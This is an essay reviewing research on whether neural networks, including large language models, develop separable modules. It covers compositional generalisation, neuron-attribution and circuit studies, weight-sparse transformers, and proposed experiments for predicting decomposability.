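In one test the target function was a smooth hill, exp(−2(x₁² + x₂²)), over a disk of radius 1. The training points came from the two quadrants where x₁ and x₂ have the same sign, and the test points came from the other two. The modular network's error was nearly the same in the unseen quadrants as in training. Its blocks had learned the squares of their inputs, up to scaling and a constant. The other two networks did much worse in the unseen quadrants. As the experimenters widened the training region, they improved gradually, but these networks came close to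 the right function only when training covered almost the whole disk. The results were similar for functions made from random sine waves.

Although the test points could lie far from any training point, each input had taken values across the whole range from −1 to 1 during training. The modular network extrapolated to new combinations of values from the training data, so the test gives no reason to expect it to work at x₁ = 2.

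Even so, two or three of the 20 modular networks failed, because the training data did not determine what each module should compute and these networks had learned different functions that also fit the training quadrants. In the simplest version, each block outputs x² for positive x and −x² for negative x, and the later layers compute exp(−2|s|) from the sum s of these outputs. If the inputs have the same sign, |s| equals x₁² + x₂² and the answer is correct. At x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = −0.6, the blocks' outputs cancel and the network returns 1 instead of 0.24. It fails even though it meets the matching condition, since every part of the network receives values like those it received in training.

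The experiment is good evidence that well-placed modules help, but it also suggests that training doesn't find them, at least when weight decay is the only penalty, as it was here. Qian and colleagues knew the form of the function and removed the unwanted connections before training began. The fully connected network, trained on the same data, could have reached the same solution by setting those weights to zero, but it didn't. Many models in neuroscience also start with modules already in place, one for each task, and so avoid the problem of discovering the tasks from the data, as *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units* (2024) points out.

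Built-in modules don't always help either. *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (2024) describes networks in which each module has to learn which part of the input to use. On a sine-wave task, a modular network with ordinary starting weights did worse than a non-modular one. The paper also describes a way to choose starting weights so that the modules use roughly the right parts of the input before training on the task. Networks that started this way could classify unseen combinations of image classes. Jarvis and colleagues' analysis of linear modules also suggests that it is difficult to get modules to specialise.

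### Data that reveal the right modules

One remedy is to train on data in which the features do not always occur together. If the data included a few photographs of cows on sand, (cow + grass)/2 would have a nonzero training error, and gradient descent would shrink the weight on grass. But cows on sand would then no longer be OOD. Adding more combinations to the training data makes the right modules easier to find, but leaves fewer unseen combinations for those modules to help with.

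Dorrell and colleagues' linear model illustrates the problem. In it, energy-efficient neurons separate two variables only if the data reach far enough into the corners of the variables' joint range. Qian and colleagues train on two quadrants, which leave out two of the corners. Within those quadrants, x₁ − x₂ never falls below −1, so a neuron that encodes this difference has half the squared bias of separate neurons for x₁ and x₂. The correlation between the inputs lowers the mixed neuron's energy further. If the data filled the whole square from −1 to 1, the difference could fall to −2, and the separate neurons would use less energy.

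So the points that would make this pressure favour separate neurons lie in the quadrants that training left out. The calculation doesn't show whether Qian and colleagues' noise-based penalty would have separated the inputs, because their networks are nonlinear and the penalty has a different form. That penalty needs a large number of examples to reveal many modules, which suggests a similar difficulty.

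Uselis and colleagues measured how many combinations of features image classifiers need to see in training to recognise new ones. Their images had two labelled features, such as colour and shape, and the training set contained only some of the possible combinations. When each feature had three values and the training set included two of the three combinations for each value, the classifiers were almost perfect on familiar combinations, but accuracy at recognising handwritten digits dropped by about 78% on new ones. In a harder version with one combination per value, accuracy still dropped by 60 to 80% even with four times as many images of the same combinations.

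Networks trained on fewer than about 10% of the combinations relied on spurious features. At moderate coverage, a linear readout could identify each feature from the network's activity, but the activity came close to a sum of one vector per feature only when coverage exceeded about 75%. Above that level, accuracy on the combinations left out of training exceeded 90% on most of the datasets. These figures are optimistic because the experimenters used the test combinations to choose the best checkpoint.

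Uselis and colleagues prove that if a network already has this additive structure, and its feature vectors are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to train a linear classifier that is right on all the others. With ten values per feature, that means 20 of the 100 combinations, whereas networks trained from scratch needed more than 75% of them to develop the structure. Training from scratch therefore didn't produce the structure over most of the range in which it would be useful.

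### Combinations that remain uncovered

The 75% figure comes from tasks with only two labelled features, and the trade-off can be much milder when tasks have many parts. Redhardt and colleagues held out between 99% and 99.9% of the possible tasks in some experiments, and plain networks did better on the held-out tasks as the total number of tasks grew. The number of training tasks needed grows more slowly than the total, so the share needed falls. With 32 modules and up to six per task, there are about 1.15 million possible combinations, and a network trained on 1% of them would have more than 1.1 million left to generalise to.

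Training can therefore produce networks that generalise out of distribution if the data cover all the parts and enough of the links between them. The evidence for this generalisation is stronger than the evidence that the networks are modular, because the experimenters didn't test them for functional modularity.

Better training on the same data can't close every gap between the modules that training favours and those that would generalise. Redhardt and colleagues show that if modules from different groups are never used together in training, several sets of modules can produce the same training data. A learner that uses only those data then needs some other basis for choosing between them, such as a built-in architecture or an implicit bias. Similarly, if every cow in the training images stands on grass, a learner can't tell from the images alone whether an animal must be on grass to count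 as a cow.

It is unclear how much real-world data meets these coverage conditions. Uselis and colleagues found that most of the noun–adjective pairs they examined never occurred in LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned images. A "melted apple", for instance, is rare or absent. As Redhardt and colleagues note, the process that generates real data is mostly unknown, so there is no list of parts to check a training set against.

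Tests of pretrained image models suggest that they have separated some features but not others. Uselis and colleagues used two combinations per feature value to estimate a vector for that value in the models' activity, then used these vectors to classify new combinations. On every dataset, the best model exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one feature, but no model did so on every feature. CLIP, which learned from images with captions, did best on colour, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone, did best on shape. Both models trained on very large and varied collections, so the difference suggests that the training objective also affects which features a model separates.

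## Modularity in large language models and the prediction of decomposability

Most of the experiments so far used small networks and tasks whose parts the experimenters knew. Large language models learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text on almost every subject, and their training doesn't specify which abilities to keep separate. Researchers have found a clear division between broad kinds of task in trained models, but the evidence for cleanly separated parts within each kind is much weaker.

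### Finding the neurons behind 46 tasks

Neuroscientists have identified different brain networks for language, formal reasoning, reasoning about physical objects and reasoning about other people. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues tested whether language models have a similar division. They gave 46 tasks to six models from four families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters each. Eight tasks tested language, 20 tested formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine tested physical reasoning and nine tested social reasoning. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so today's best models are considerably more capable.

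Each task consists of pairs of prompts that are almost the same but have different correct answers. One arithmetic pair is 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. A language pair might begin "The key on the table" and "The keys on the table", so that the next word should be "is" in one case and "are" in the other. To find the neurons that matter for a task, Han and colleagues used attribution patching, which takes four steps:

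1. Run the model on both prompts and record the activity z of every neuron at the last token before the answer.
2. Calculate M, the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the answer to the other prompt.
3. Calculate the rate at which M rises with each neuron's activity (the gradient of M).
4. Multiply this rate by the difference in the neuron's activity between the two prompts.

The result for neuron i is

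attributionᵢ = (zᵢ(original) − zᵢ(alternative)) × ∂M/∂zᵢ

If a neuron's activity is 2.0 on the original prompt and 0.5 on the alternative, and the rate is 0.1, its attribution is 0.15, so replacing 2.0 with 0.5 should lower M by about 0.15. The estimate is exact only if M changes linearly, but it covers every neuron at once. Testing the neurons one by one would take over a million runs of the model for each pair.

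The neurons in this study are the hidden nodes of the model's feed-forward layers. The analysis leaves out the attention heads, which move information between tokens. For each task, the experimenters added up each neuron's attributions over all the pairs and kept the 0.1% with the highest totals, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

### Overlap between tasks and the effect of disabling neurons

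Han and colleagues measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If the lists are of equal length, these figures mean that two tasks share about 23% of their top neurons when they are in the same domain and about 6% when they are not. Two random lists would share only 0.1%, so even tasks in different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance.

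The researchers then tested whether these neurons affect performance. They took the top neurons for one task, ran the model on a second task, and set those neurons to the activity they would have had on the second task's alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points when they weren't.

| Domain of the disabled neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains |
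|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant.

This intervention does more than remove information, because it gives the model evidence for the wrong answer. In one model, Qwen2.5-32B, the experimenters also held the neurons at their average activity. Accuracy on other tasks in the same domain then fell by only 6.2 points for language, 8.0 for formal reasoning, 1.8 for physical reasoning and 1.9 for social reasoning. Accuracy on tasks in other domains fell by about 0.6 points, so the effect was still larger within a domain than across domains. But the model kept most of its ability without these neurons, so it must also use other neurons for each domain.

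The separation is also weaker in larger sets of neurons. When Han and colleagues used the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. This is partly because larger lists overlap more by chance, but the interventions showed the same trend. In Qwen2.5-32B, disabling the top 5% lowered scores by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points across them.

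Tasks in the same domain also tend to use similar words, which might explain the overlap without any specialised computation. To check this, the experimenters grouped the tasks by prompt similarity, using four measures. None of these recovered the four domains as well as neuron overlap did. The controls compared only prompts, so some neurons may still appear on several lists because the tasks call for similar answers, such as numbers.

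GPT-2, a much older model with 124 million parameters, did well on the language tasks but usually favoured the same answer for both prompts of a reasoning pair. Its top neurons were divided between language and everything else, but not clearly among the three kinds of reasoning. So the prompts and the method don't automatically produce the four domains. The comparison with newer models can't show whether separation helps a model to reason, because attribution patching can detect little when a model doesn't distinguish between the two prompts.

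### Whether interference explains the separation

Han and colleagues suggest that interference alone may be enough to produce this organisation. Brains might keep functions apart to save energy, but a language model's loss has no term for the number of active neurons. Interference could still arise, because predicting the end of a detective novel can require logic, physics and a guess at people's motives all at once. If the same neurons handled all three, the tasks could interfere with each other during both processing and learning.

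The argument about energy is sound, because if the separation appears in models that are under no pressure to save energy, then that pressure isn't necessary for it. The argument for interference is weaker, because the experimenters examined finished models and did not vary any pressure during training. All six models learned from varied text, and all have activation functions that act on each neuron separately. Without a comparison model with less interference, the results can't show which of these features mattered.

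The same pattern could arise because related tasks require some of the same representations. Adding numbers written as digits and adding numbers written as words both require the model to represent quantities, but not concepts used in social reasoning, such as embarrassment. Training could therefore lead the model to use different neurons for arithmetic and social reasoning even if the gradients from the two tasks never conflicted.

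Two comparisons within the study also fit poorly with the idea that interference between tasks is enough to produce separation. GPT-2 learned from varied text with far less capacity, so its tasks should have interfered more, yet its reasoning domains showed no clear separation. If limited capacity drives separation, larger models should separate their domains less. The ratio of within-domain to cross-domain overlap did fall from 4.8 to 4.1 between the Qwen models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, but it rose from 3.5 to 4.3 between the Mistral models with 24 and 123 billion. Neither comparison is decisive, because these models differ in more than size.

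A direct test would train two otherwise identical models and remove the conflict between domains in one of them. Whenever the gradients g_A and g_B of two domains have a negative dot product, the training program could replace g_A with

g_A − (g_A · g_B / |g_B|²) g_B

For example, if g_A = (1, 0) and g_B = (−1, 1), the dot product is −1 and the corrected g_A is (0.5, 0.5), which is perpendicular to g_B. To a first approximation, a small step on domain A then no longer harms domain B. If the model trained with this correction separated its domains as much as the model trained without it, interference in learning could not be the main cause of the separation. Collisions on a single input would need a different test, such as training on texts that each involve only one kind of reasoning.

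### Complete circuits overlap more

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, got a less clear-cut result. In five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, they compared five tasks about the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, with five about using language, such as tracking which object is in which box.

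For each task, they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections between attention heads and feed-forward layers that can do the task almost alone. They tested a candidate circuit by giving every connection outside it the activity from a prompt with a different answer. The circuit had to preserve at least 85% of the model's performance. This requirement is stricter than the one for a list of influential neurons, because a circuit that leaves out a necessary step will fail.

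The median overlap was 0.15 between two form tasks and 0.11 both between two use tasks and between tasks from different groups. The circuits for form were therefore barely more similar to each other than to the circuits for use. Every circuit included every feed-forward layer. When Hanna and colleagues left out the connections that all the circuits shared, the median overlap over all pairs fell only from 0.11 to 0.10.

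These results may conflict less with those of Han and colleagues than they seem to. The overlap was 0.15 within a group and 0.11 across groups, a ratio of about 1.4, which matches the ratio for the top 5% of neurons in the larger study. The exact match is a coincidence, because the two studies measured different things in different models. But both suggest that domains differ most in their most influential parts and share much of the rest.

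Hanna and colleagues found more separation when they ran one task's circuit on another task. On a scale where 0 means no better than a fully corrupted model and 1 means as good as the whole model, the median score was 0.11 between form tasks and 0.14 between use tasks. Across the two groups, it was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. Grouping the tasks by these scores put all the form tasks together. Even so, a median of 0.11 means a circuit for one form task typically recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on another.

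Both studies started from tasks that people had already sorted into groups. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, instead searched for modules without labels in three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Their algorithm divides the neurons and input texts together into K matching groups, moving one neuron or text at a time to whichever group gives the best score. The score is higher when activity within matching groups is strong and lower when group sizes are very uneven.

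With K = 10, one group of neurons corresponded to programming. With K = 20, this group split into narrower ones, including one for analysing and debugging code. For the largest model with K = 20, a simple classifier using only the average activity of each group identified a text's category with 82% accuracy. K-means, an ordinary clustering method, reached 80%.

This is evidence that neurons respond to different subjects, but it doesn't show that the modules are separate. The algorithm assigns each neuron to exactly one module, so the modules can't overlap, however the model is organized. It also always returns K groups, and the experimenter chooses K. Finally, activity shows only which neurons respond to programming. Testing whether performance depends on those neurons for programming but not for other subjects requires an intervention.

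### How separate domains can contain duplicated parts

A model can use separate neurons for arithmetic and language and still learn addition twice. Suppose it uses 130 neurons to add numbers written as digits and 130 to add numbers written as words. Thirty neurons belong to both sets and help produce the answer, while the other 100 in each set form a separate adder for that format. The two sets share 30 of their 230 distinct neurons, or 13%, which is about the average overlap that Han and colleagues found within domains. If the language tasks use none of these neurons, their overlap with arithmetic is zero.

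Disabling the neurons for one format would also damage addition in the other, because the two share 30 neurons, but it would not affect grammar. By both tests, arithmetic would look like a module. But correcting a mistake in the adder for digits would leave the same mistake in the adder for words.

Kumar and colleagues worry about this kind of fracture in large models. They give the example of a model with one mechanism for arithmetic in calculus and another for arithmetic in physics. If it learns a better method of calculation while training on calculus, its arithmetic in physics doesn't improve.

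The same feature of training could produce both the separation and the duplication. In the small networks of Csordás and colleagues, sharing depended more on whether tasks had the same inputs and outputs than on whether they used the same operation. This tendency separates arithmetic from grammar, because their inputs and outputs differ. It can also separate additions that arrive in different formats, leaving the network with two adders. Interference does not push training to merge the adders afterwards, since neither harms the other. A penalty on weights or connections might, because one adder needs fewer of them than two.

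It is unclear how much duplication real language models contain. Han and colleagues report that arithmetic problems in different formats use the same neurons, which is evidence against a completely separate adder for each format. However, two tasks in a domain differ in about 77% of their top neurons on average. Some of that difference is desirable, since a syllogism and a multiplication need different steps.

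Hanna and colleagues found that in Llama-3 8B, the circuit for simple arithmetic did not overlap especially strongly with the circuit for giving a year later than a stated one, although both tasks involve numbers. Even the circuits for naming a country's capital and for naming the country from its capital had an overlap of only 0.43. These results don't prove duplication, because the circuits might differ for good reasons. One could test for duplication by training a model to correct a specific mistake in one format, changing only the weights in that format's circuit, and measuring whether the mistake also disappears in the other format.

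A language model can also separate parts of a domain without using separate neurons for them. Saha and colleagues learned a linear map from pairs of sentences that shared either a meaning or a grammatical template but used different words. They found separate subspaces for syntax and meaning, even though the same neurons took part in both. They evaluated the subspaces by checking which sentences lay closest together in each. This shows what information a subspace contains, but it is weaker evidence than showing that the model loses one ability and keeps the other.

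### Language models with very few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) changed a training pressure in language models and measured the result. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code and allowed only a small fraction of the weights to be nonzero. After every update, they kept the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

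They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. They held every deleted node at its average activity. The circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (dense) model with the same training loss on the code.

The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened a string, and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. These components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, few enough that a person can check what else they might do.

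Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It measures nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. From their understanding of this one circuit, Gao and colleagues predicted that an unusually long list would dilute the signal and cause the model to omit the second bracket. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

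This is good evidence that a limit on connections makes circuits smaller, since the comparison held the training loss constant. It doesn't establish that the circuits are modules, because a small circuit can still use neurons that other tasks need. Testing for that would require disabling the circuit and measuring performance on those other tasks. In more complicated tasks, Gao and colleagues found that concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also did other work, though much less than in dense models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

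Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models to become as efficient as dense ones. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with linear maps to translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, the dense model's answer changed too. These results are preliminary and cover only a couple of simple behaviours.

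Nobody has a complete account of how a large dense model works. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to provide one by decomposing networks into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has shifted towards research it expects to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A team at Google DeepMind announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

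These decisions are weak evidence about modularity. Lindsey gives reasons that don't depend on whether models have separate parts, such as the need to investigate recent misbehaviour and the concern that models' written reasoning will reveal fewer problems. A complete account also requires much more than separate parts. Even if formal reasoning shared no neurons with anything else, someone would still have to work out what its thousands of neurons compute.

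### Predictions that experiments could test

Each route by which training might produce modules leads to a prediction about what should happen when the training conditions change.

| Training condition | Predicted effect on modularity | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Task diversity | Increases if the added tasks conflict; changes little if one solution suits them all | Train equal-sized models on the same amount of text from one, two or four domains, with and without the correction that removes gradient conflicts |
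| Spare capacity | Decreases if a shortage of room causes separation; increases if large networks can be trained only with most interactions near zero | Train networks of different widths on the same data to the same loss |
| Penalties and noise | Increases with a price on connections or noise that grows with activity; changes little with weight decay | Add one pressure at a time, at strengths that raise the training loss equally |
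| Data coverage | Brings modules closer to the features that vary separately as more combinations appear | Keep the number of examples fixed, vary the share of combinations, then disable parts and test the combinations left out |
| Changing tasks | Increases if new tasks keep recombining the same subtasks; need not increase if training repeats one switch | Compare a stream of new tasks, one repeated switch, and a fixed mixture of the same tasks |
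| Implicit bias | Increases without any added pressure if modular solutions have a lower learning coefficient λ | Train many networks from different starting weights to the same loss, and compare λ with modularity |
| Choice among finished models | Increases if some candidates are modular and modular ones score better on the test | Compare the winner of a test on new data with a randomly chosen candidate |

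The experiments need models of similar ability, since a weak model may look less modular simply because it can't do the tasks, as may have happened with GPT-2. The experiments should also measure modularity by disabling both neurons and subspaces. A penalty might move existing modules from subspaces into single neurons, which would look like a new separation if only neurons were tested.

Measuring only the overlap between domains can miss duplicated parts, so the tasks should include the same operation in different formats, such as addition in digits and in words. A modular network without duplication would use largely the same parts for both.

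Comparing released models can't replace these experiments, because newer models usually have both more parameters and more varied training data than older ones. If spare capacity lowers modularity and task diversity raises it, the two effects could cancel, and a comparison over time would show neither.

The evidence is also stronger for some rows than for others. Controlled experiments in small networks support the prediction about penalties, and Gao and colleagues extended part of this to language models by showing that a hard limit on connections shrinks circuits. The predictions about task diversity and changing tasks still rest on small networks and on observations of finished models. Even the direction of spare capacity's effect is uncertain.

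### Forecasting whether a model can be taken apart

Even if modular systems generalise better, capable AI won't necessarily be modular, because other systems may also generalise well, as the plain networks of Redhardt and colleagues did. The expected benefit of modularity on unseen data also can't influence gradient descent, which never uses that data.

Once observed, good generalisation can still be evidence of modularity. Suppose that 20% of training runs produce a modular network, and that 90% of modular networks pass a certain test on new data, compared with 60% of the others. Then 18% of all runs produce a modular network that passes, and 48% produce a non-modular network that passes. A network that passes is therefore modular with probability 18/66, or about 27%. The test raises the probability from 20%, but the result depends heavily on that starting figure, which comes from the conditions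 of training, so a forecast of modularity has to start from those conditions.

For example, if training strictly limits connections, the model will probably have small circuits. Someone could then trace a simple behaviour through a few weights and predict where it will fail, as with the brackets. Before changing a circuit, they would still have to check what else uses its nodes. The forecast of small circuits applies only to models trained with such a limit, and companies are unlikely to train their most capable models this way because of the cost.

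Predicting decomposability from varied training data is less certain but applies to more models. If a model learns several broad domains well, its most influential neurons will probably differ between them, as they did in all six models that Han and colleagues examined. An investigator would then know where to start looking and might be able to weaken one domain while largely sparing the others. This separation is too coarse for correcting a single wrong fact or bad habit. In the six models, it was also weakest for social reasoning, probably the most important domain for detecting deception.

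If the training data cover enough combinations of familiar parts, we can predict that the model will handle many new combinations. We can't infer much from this about whether we can change one part separately, because the computations for that part may still be spread over shared neurons or exist in several copies.

Developers who want decomposable models can also test for decomposability directly. They could correct the same mistake, such as an error in addition, in several candidate models by changing only a small part of each. The correction should work whether sums are written in digits, words or computer code, and it should leave other abilities unchanged. Choosing the candidate that does best would favour models that people can edit, whether or not they also generalise better.
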